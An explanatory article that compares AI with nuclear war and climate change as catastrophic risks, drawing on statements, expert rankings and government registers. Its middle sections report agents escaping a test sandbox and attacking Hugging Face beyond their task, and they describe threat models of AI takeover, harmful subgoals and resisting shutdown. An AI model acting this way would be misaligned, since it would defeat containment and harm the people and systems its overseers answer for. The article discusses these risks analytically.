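# Should AI rank with nuclear weapons and climate change as a global catastrophic risk?

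## The 2023 extinction statement and what it means to rank a risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Expert panels, governments and forecasters have since also placed AI beside nuclear war and climate change, and people who dispute the comparison often begin with this statement.

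*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed signatories who were professors studying pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he signed because the world had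 ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and he hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, kept the text short because he wanted the support of experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and the remedies. A long list of proposals "dilutes the message", he told Roose. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a longer letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Hendrycks left out the pause, and the heads of those laboratories signed his statement. Meyer was suspicious, since the executives could advertise the power of their technology by signing without accepting any limit on it.

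The statement's brevity makes it hard to use as a ranking. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not specify what the risks were, how severe they were or who should reduce them. They also gave no probability, and "alongside" does not mean "equal to". Someone who thought extinction by AI very unlikely could sign in good faith if they thought the danger deserved far more work than it was getting. CAIS itself went further and made a claim about size in the headline of its press release, which put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories signed only the statement.

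Climate change does not appear in the statement, and CAIS gave no reason for the omission in its press release. Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a web forum, argued over it. One was surprised, because climate change seemed to be the major risk the world was handling well, so treating AI like pandemics and nuclear war would be little comfort. Another preferred the shorter list, arguing that AI, like nuclear and biological weapons, involves few actors and a more abrupt kind of disaster. Critics read climate change into the statement anyway. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* included an objection to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics".

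Fifteen years earlier, hardly anyone would have bothered to object. When Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited the academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, they gave AI one chapter, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher outside the universities. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide readership in 2014. Researchers in the industry were soon working on the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his own start to 2016. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates that placed AI above every other existential risk. The risk's public standing changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The pause letter followed in March 2023, and Hinton left Google that spring, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.

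### Terms, and four things a ranking can compare

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. A nuclear war whose smoke ruined harvests on several continents would qualify even if most people survived. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that an event kills every human being. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuilt. Some laws and reports use "existential" for extinction alone, which makes it easy to mistakenly compare figures that measure different things.

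The debate about AI keeps returning to two routes to disaster, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. The nuclear counterpart is a leader who orders a first strike. Loss of control means harm done by AI systems that act against human intentions and that nobody can correct. A loose parallel in climate change is thawing permafrost, which could keep releasing greenhouse gases after people cut their own emissions. Bengio's 2023 account, which DW summarised, covers both. A malevolent person might give an AI a destructive goal. Even without malice, the designers might specify a goal badly, the system might adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal, or competition might favour systems that act selfishly.

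AI can also be a risk amplifier, making other dangers more likely or worse. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have safeguards. They added that this could change if militaries built AI into their decision-making, according to *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

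A ranking can then compare any of four things.

| What the ranking compares | The question | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable is the disaster? | The chance that a state uses a nuclear weapon in war before 2050 |
| Severity | How much harm would it do? | The deaths from blast, fallout and famine if the United States and Russia fired their full arsenals |
| Evidence | How well do we know the likelihood and the severity? | Thermometer records show global warming directly; for nuclear winter, scientists rely on computer models |
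| Priority | How much effort does it deserve? | Whether the next billion dollars should go to cutting emissions or to securing warheads |

Ranking risks by likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by expected deaths. Suppose that one danger has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10 million people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. The first is a hundred times more likely, but multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected toll of 1 million deaths for the first and 8 million for the second. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public debate, refers to the principle that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability that should make people take notice. The calculation is only as reliable as the probability used, however, and for AI that probability is disputed.

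Priority also depends on whether effort can reduce the risk. In the forum discussion, one reader argued that ozone depletion did not belong among the major risks because governments had fixed it by regulating a couple of hundred factories. Another replied that people should judge a risk by the harm it would do if nobody intervened. The first reader was ranking by priority and the second by severity, so both could be right. The signatories of the CAIS statement made a claim about priority, and most of the dispute since has been about how likely the harm is and what evidence supports that estimate.

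### Who stands where

Hinton has become the best-known defender of the comparison. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone a reasonable estimate but added that nobody really knows how to make one, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, and now thinks it may be ten years or less. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research, a criticism that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed against such forecasts in general. In October Hinton, now citing 10 to 20%, replied that he was not predicting anything, as 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning, and that the number is meant to convey that the risk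 is serious. On that account, he is using a probability to argue that the risk deserves priority, and it would be a mistake to compare his figure with a measured frequency.

Hinton worries mainly about loss of control. In September he argued that, even without a bad actor, AI systems "may derive subgoals" that lead them to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He also thinks a takeover by AI would leave no second chance. In November he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Bengio remains deeply concerned as well. In 2023 he recommended forbidding AI systems, for the time being, from pursuing goals and taking actions in the real world, but companies have since built and sold agents that do both.

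LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he does not worry about extinction "at all". The interview followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the enclosures meant to contain such agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable". In Seoul on 12 October he described an AI takeover as science fiction. He said that present systems are not intelligent enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will appear all at once because progress comes gradually across many fields. He also said that, with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

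LeCun's explanation, a leaky sandbox, covers only how the agents got out, which is half of what happened in July. He said they were doing exactly what they had been asked to do, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. The comparison with jets also assumes that standards are in place, but Hinton is worried because they are missing.

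The heads of the AI laboratories compare the technology they build with nuclear or climate risk. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That October, Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Amodei has compared limits on the speed of AI progress with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent (Associated Press, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, ABC News, 2026).

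In September 2026, leaders of AI companies went from comparing AI with other risks to calling for a slowdown. On the 12th Amodei published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall well short of extinction, but he expected the scale of the harm to grow with the systems' abilities. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to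 teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Altman agreed that slowing down would have drawbacks but held that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Amodei wrote in November that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He also argued that the odds of catastrophe are not fixed, since they depend on how people build and govern the systems. If he is right, any single estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is partly a forecast of human conduct, as estimates for nuclear war are.

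Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, and Huang's advice is to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, objects that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

Techno-optimists, who see faster technological progress as the main remedy for human problems, reject the whole category of existential risk from AI. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that it is a category error to imagine AI deciding to kill people, because AI is code that people write and run, with no desires of its own. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* later that year, he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology and argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. But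 Hinton's argument about subgoals does not depend on AI having desires, since a system that pursues an assigned goal with enough skill can do harm along the way without wanting anything. That does not answer Andreessen's point about deaths from delay, which matters when deciding how much priority to give AI risk. Amodei also expects AI to help cure most major diseases.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts

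Scholars of AI ethics criticized the statement for a different reason. They argued that public attention is limited, that talk of extinction draws it away from present harms, and that AI companies benefit from the diversion. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, had shown in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to a third of cases, but almost never misjudged the sex of lighter-skinned men. The linguist Emily Bender responded to the statement by urging concern for the "real harms" that companies were doing in the name of AI. The editors of *Nature* joined these critics in June 2023, writing in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

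A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, so its attention is limited. The limit is less obvious for the public, since a frightening headline may draw in readers who had never thought about AI, and some of them may go on to care about biased software. Present harms and existential risks also don't always compete for attention. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms to society can magnify other existential risks. If so, work on present harms also helps to reduce existential risk.

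Critics see several ways AI companies could gain from warning about extinction. An essayist in The Wire Science observed that AI firms spend far less by pointing at a hypothetical threat than by repairing the damage they are already doing. Sacks, from the opposite political side, suspects a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms already in the lead. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks doomsday stories help the laboratories recruit. But a company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, and the motive is harder to establish than the critics suggest. LeCun, who has no sympathy for the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, wrote that executives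 express more fear in private than in public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT alone could explain the surges in both investment and worry, without the worry having fed the investment.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws the public away from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned some participants to read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first study then rated what AI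 was capable of causing. Those in the second were asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant each would be, and those in the third were asked all three questions.

The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale of 1 to 5. Concern about immediate harms did not fall to match. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points, and in the third, participants considered these harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. One result in the second study leaned toward the critics' view. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger third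 study did not replicate this effect, and its estimate was slightly positive.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which a frightened reader stops caring about bias or lost jobs. But it comes from a single reading of five headlines, whereas the critics complain of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between them. Hoes put the finding more modestly than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Extinction talk also may not hold public attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built on it had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental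 health.

Buolamwini argued in 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts resources and lawmakers' attention. The experiments do not test that claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open. Answering them would require counting hearings, bills and research grants before and after May 2023, and then separating the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

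## How three expert rankings place AI: the Doomsday Clock, the Lancet Commission and the World Economic Forum

Three groups of experts published assessments in 2026 that cover AI, nuclear war and climate change together, and they differ widely on where AI ranks. The board that sets the Doomsday Clock described AI mostly as something that amplifies other risks. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* put AI in the top tier of threats with nuclear war, and climate change one tier down. The World Economic Forum's survey ranked AI 30th among risks over two years and 5th over ten, and nuclear weapons were not in the ten-year top ten.

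### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a magazine and non-profit organisation founded soon after Hiroshima by scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board sets the time once a year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to a release reposted by ZNetwork. On 27 January 2026 the Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its reasons included the coming expiry of the New START limits on American and Russian arsenals, fighting between nuclear-armed states, and a lack of progress on climate change, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*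 (2026). The board cited AI as a source of false information.

For its first sixty years the Clock was mainly about nuclear war. The board added climate change to its reasoning in 2007. It added AI more gradually, as one of several emerging technologies, until it gave generative AI a separate passage in January 2024, after ChatGPT's first full year. The board's main statement for 2026, as reposted by CND Salisbury, lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "apocalyptic dangers", beside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. It describes only the AI threat as "potential".

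The board explained its concerns about AI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), a companion piece that also covers space weapons, missile defence and cuts to American science. The most direct link it draws between AI and catastrophe is through nuclear command. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board thinks this could still be dangerous if commanders rely too heavily on "black-box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can inspect. An officer with a few minutes to judge whether a radar signal is a missile might have no way to check the system's answer. The board also notes that some researchers fear people will use AI to design new pathogens. It gives more space to disinformation, and expects AI to keep distorting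 public debate in ways that hamper work on "urgent major threats like nuclear war, pandemics, and climate change".

In each of these cases AI amplifies other risks. Someone still has to launch the missile or release the germ, and false information does its worst damage by keeping people from dealing with other problems. A commander who trusts a bad program is making a human mistake. The board does not discuss loss of control in the piece, perhaps partly because it was writing six months before the Hugging Face incident. But Hinton and Bengio had been warning about loss of control since 2023, so the board almost certainly knew of the idea.

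The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' companion piece on nuclear weapons, *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), barely mentions AI. The board reviews the war in Ukraine, the 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran. It mentions military AI once, as a field in which the great powers want to be first. The remedies it proposes are limits on warheads, talks between adversaries and an end to nuclear testing.

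Critics have long objected that the board publishes no weights for the dangers it considers and no scale for converting danger into seconds. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much, if any, of January's four-second move was due to AI. The starting point was arbitrary. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the Clock, set it at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. The Clock was at seven minutes again throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began and ended between two settings. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, has complained that the Clock now mixes a "grab bag of threats". Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), dismissed it as a political stunt.

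The Bulletin replies that its board works like a doctor, who bases a diagnosis on test results and things that are harder to measure. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, calls the Clock "a metaphor" and "a call to action". That is a fair defence of the Clock as a warning, but it concedes that the Clock is not a measurement. The board also moves the hands according to whether leaders have acted on the dangers, so they can move towards midnight because leaders have responded worse to a danger that has hardly changed. The Clock therefore has more to do with priority than with likelihood. Much of the board's complaint about AI concerns how governments have responded. It objects that the Trump administration revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and that the European Union is under pressure to weaken its AI Act.

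### The Lancet Commission

*The Lancet* announced its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. Its two chairs are Natalia Kanem, who used to run the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) and founded the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide count of what kills and disables people. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) named threats including pandemics, climate change, conflict, obesity and antimicrobial resistance. It did not name AI, but it allowed for threats that might emerge. In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray recalled that AI was on the commissioners' own list from the beginning and that there was "a lot of giggling" about it.

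The Lancet Commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. It defined a threat broadly, as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. It measured that loss in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission compared plausible best and worst courses of events for each threat between 2025 and 2100. The difference between them is the loss that policy could prevent.

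Fifteen threats came to more than a billion DALYs each, and a billion is about twice the toll of Covid-19. Obesity leads with 23.1 billion, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality, according to Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. Smoking, high blood pressure, conventional war, naturally occurring pandemics and climate change are in the same tier. The commissioners put only nuclear war and malicious AI in the tier above, which is for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100.

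They judged both to be unlikely. Some coverage made that easy to miss, including the Common Dreams headline *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), though the summary under it does call the likelihood low. The summary also warns of an "apocalypse", a word from an editorial that *The Lancet* published alongside the Commission's findings, according to bdnews24.com's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026). Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk" at the launch.

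The commissioners could not model extinction as they had modelled obesity, because there is no record of past cases. They relied on expert opinion and on superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commissioners' figures for AI come from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, gives a collective figure of 10%, which matches neither number. The top tier rests on much weaker evidence than the one below it, and the commissioners seem to have known this, since Cribb reports that they called their conclusion about the two risks "tenuous".

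Being able to kill everyone was not enough to put a threat in the top tier. The commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because either is very unlikely before 2100. They also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might be unable to fight. Nobody has made such organisms, and the commissioners thought it too early to quantify the danger.

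In the nuclear pathway, hunger causes most of the deaths. Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and food systems break down in countries far from the war. The commissioners' estimates range from no deaths, if no war happens, to extinction, which according to Cribb means fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about two incidents every three years. No comparable record existed for AI when the 2022 forecasters gave their estimates.

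The commissioners describe several ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In the best known, someone uses AI to design a new disease. Murray told Stanford Medicine that he takes this more seriously than a natural pandemic because a natural pathogen that is too lethal tends to burn out, killing its hosts before they infect others. A person who builds a weapon does not care whether the germ survives in the long run. This argument is sound but incomplete, because even a designed germ has to reach people before it can kill them. To threaten the whole species, it would need to spread for a long time without symptoms, or attackers would have to release it in many places at once.

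The remaining pathways include deliberate attacks on governments and financial systems, and AI errors that get into medicine and the food supply. These could do enormous harm, though it is hard to see how a financial collapse would kill everyone. The last pathway is loss of control. Cribb quotes the commissioners on AI systems "creating subgoals that lead to human disempowerment or elimination". This is very close to Hinton's argument, and it makes the label "malicious AI" misleading. Most news coverage focused on the weapons and ignored loss of control.

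Climate change missed the top tier because the commissioners did not think it could wipe out humanity by 2100. Continued growth in fossil-fuel emissions would cause about 1.89 billion more DALYs than a low-emission course, mostly through heat, dirty air, malnutrition, floods and storms. Murray calls the risk serious but says that a world too hot for human survival does not seem possible this century. He says climate scientists persuaded the commissioners to look as far ahead as 2100 by pointing out that today's carbon will have effects for two or three hundred years. The cut-off matters because most of those years come after 2100, and Cribb lists climate change as a third extinction risk for later centuries.

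Murray also said in June that it "probably" does not matter whether the risk of extinction from AI is 1, 5 or 10%, because any of these would be a real risk. He is right when the question is whether AI belongs on a list, but the number matters a great deal for comparing AI with the other items, as a rough calculation in DALYs, the Commission's unit, shows. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs.

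| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected loss | Compared with the Commission's other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 1.3 billion DALYs | Below climate change (1.89 billion) |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 9.6 billion DALYs | Five times climate change, less than half of obesity (23.1 billion) |
| 10% (the top of Murray's range) | 32 billion DALYs | Above obesity |

The calculation leaves out people not yet born and assumes that policy could remove the whole risk, which is optimistic. Murray thinks governments could make biological attacks harder by monitoring who buys the ingredients for synthetic DNA, and could make hospitals more resilient. He thinks alignment is harder, because the laboratories say that competition with China prevents them from slowing down. Three months after he made this argument, the heads of several of those laboratories endorsed a slowdown.

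### The World Economic Forum survey

The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, surveys experts every year about 33 global risks. More than 1,300 people answered the survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Each respondent picked the one risk most likely to set off a material global crisis in the current year. Respondents also estimated the likely severity of every risk over the next two and ten years on a scale of 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by score.

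| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | Outside the top ten |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1 | 19 |

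AI climbs more places between the two horizons than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as still distant, or count them under other headings such as misinformation. The first explanation doesn't fit well with the ranking for 2026 alone, in which AI came eighth. But only 4% of respondents, about fifty people, chose AI in that ranking. When everyone has a single vote, a small group of very worried people can lift a risk into the top ten, but the same group makes little difference to an average score.

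Nuclear war has no separate entry. The nearest one, "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", combines several kinds of weapon with accidents. In the ranking of risks over the next ten years, it reached the top ten only among respondents under 30, who placed it tenth. Some of the worry about nuclear war was probably reflected in the entry for state-based armed conflict instead. Climate change is also spread over several entries, but these take the top places.

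If respondents had rated only how much harm each event would do, nuclear weapons would surely have ranked near the top. They must have ranked low because respondents thought nuclear war unlikely. Extreme weather happens every year, so respondents had no such reason to mark it down. Each person presumably weighs likelihood against harm differently, so nobody can derive a probability from the score. The scale also stops at 7, so someone who gives AI a 7 for mass unemployment and someone who gives it a 7 for human extinction have recorded the same answer.

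Respondents may well have had unemployment in mind, since the Forum's own chapter on AI covers labour markets as well as societies and global security. They were also less gloomy about technology than about any other category of risk. Over ten years, 18% expected a calm or stable outlook for technology, while close to three-quarters expected a turbulent or stormy one for the environment. AI's fifth place therefore does not mean that 1,300 experts endorsed the CAIS statement.

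### Public opinion, and why the rankings disagree

In June 2023, a few days after CAIS published its statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to about 2,400 American adults and asked whether they agreed. Roughly six in ten did, and about a quarter disagreed. Like the statement, the poll compares the priority of AI and older dangers rather than their likelihood. The answers are also more than three years old, from a time when most people had barely used a chatbot.

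Experts rank nuclear war and climate change in opposite orders on the Lancet Commission's list and the Forum's. Neither danger changed enough between January and October 2026 to account for that, so the difference must come from the questions they were asked. Extreme weather is certain to do harm within ten years but very unlikely to kill everyone by 2100, while a nuclear war may well not happen in the next ten years but could conceivably end in extinction. The Clock's board considers a different question, whether leaders are getting better or worse at handling the dangers. Nuclear weapons were bound to dominate its answer in a year when the last treaty on the two largest arsenals was about to lapse.

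AI ranks high on both of the other lists, for different reasons. The Lancet commissioners ranked it by its worst case, an engineered pandemic or a system beyond human control. The Forum's respondents could score it high for job losses alone, and many may have had nothing worse in mind. Its high rank in the Forum's survey therefore does little to support its rank on the Lancet list.

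## How governments classify AI beside nuclear war and climate change

Governments list dangers to decide who must prepare for what. The British government treats both AI and climate change as long-running problems and does not score them, but it puts a nuclear strike between other countries on its chart of emergencies. In the United States, researchers working for the Department of Homeland Security compared all three dangers in one table but declined to rank them by probability.

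### Britain's National Risk Register

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July and covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. Each risk is assigned to a department, which must estimate its likelihood and impact, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published the same day. Panels of technical and scientific experts then review the estimates.

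Each risk in the UK's National Risk Register has a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines a likelihood of 1 as a chance below 0.2%, 3 as 1 to 5%, and 5 as more than 25%. These are chances over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, which include human welfare, essential services, the economy and the international order.

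Only acute risks go through this process. The British government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and a chronic risk as a long-running problem that gradually damages security, the economy or ways of life. It classifies both AI and climate change as chronic risks, so neither appears on the chart of likelihood against impact.

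The acute risk closest to nuclear war is "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes a state that wrongly believes an attack is imminent and launches a nuclear strike. In 2026 officials appear to have rated this risk 4 for impact and 1 to 5% for likelihood, the same ratings as heatwaves and major floods. A failure of the water supply scores 5 for impact. The order would be absurd in a list of global catastrophes, but the register measures harm to Britain and its interests, and the entry excludes any war in which Britain or an ally takes part. Officials presumably also left out nuclear winter because they considered it too extreme for a reasonable worst case.

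Climate change has no score of its own on the chart, but officials can raise the scores of acute events like heatwaves, floods and storms as the climate warms. They also have to consider how AI might worsen other risks. The guide's example is that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. However, no entry in the guide's list of significant risks describes an emergency that begins with an AI system acting on its own.

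The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first assessment of long-term risks, does not score them for probability and impact. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science argued that such scores work less well for systemic and enduring problems. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. One of their examples combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of people trained to defend against it. The analysis lists 26 risks without ranking them, including AI, climate change, plant pests and skills shortages. A year later, the Cabinet Office's progress report described AI's dangers as risks to jobs, the economy and social trust, along with cyberattacks and deepfakes.

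Ministers had used much stronger language in 2023. In an October speech, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the CAIS statement on extinction and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI "completely". He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. A week later, Britain and the other governments at its AI summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control". In August, Sunak's government had classed AI as a chronic risk in its risk register. These positions are compatible because a minister can think a disaster deserves attention without thinking that the emergency services should rehearse for it within five years.

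### Should the register include loss of control?

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the Cabinet Office, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss of control. He did not say whether the next edition would include it. The guide to the July edition describes new entries on data infrastructure, cyberattacks on water companies and interference in democracy, among others, but none on loss of control.

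There are sensible reasons for leaving it out. Officials would have to estimate the chance of losing control within two or five years, but experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate. A county emergency planner also couldn't use a scenario in which everyone dies. And the government already prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. For example, a hospital that loses power needs a generator whether the cause is a storm or an AI system.

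Officials have estimated the likelihood of highly uncertain risks before. The register includes "disease X", a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, and gives it a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25%. Officials have centuries of past pandemics to go on, whereas the record of AI incidents is very short. But the score for disease X still rests on a judgement about something that has never happened in that form, and a wide range for AI would at least show planners how unsure the experts are.

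Plans for ordinary power cuts don't cover everything, because an AI system that resists being shut down can change its behaviour in response to the people trying to stop it, which a storm cannot do. RAND's European arm studied such incidents for the British government, and in July 2025 it recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers prepare rapid ways to contain it. An entry in the register would make one department answerable for a plan. That September, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined the country's readiness for AI emergencies in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, which warned of a growing risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure.

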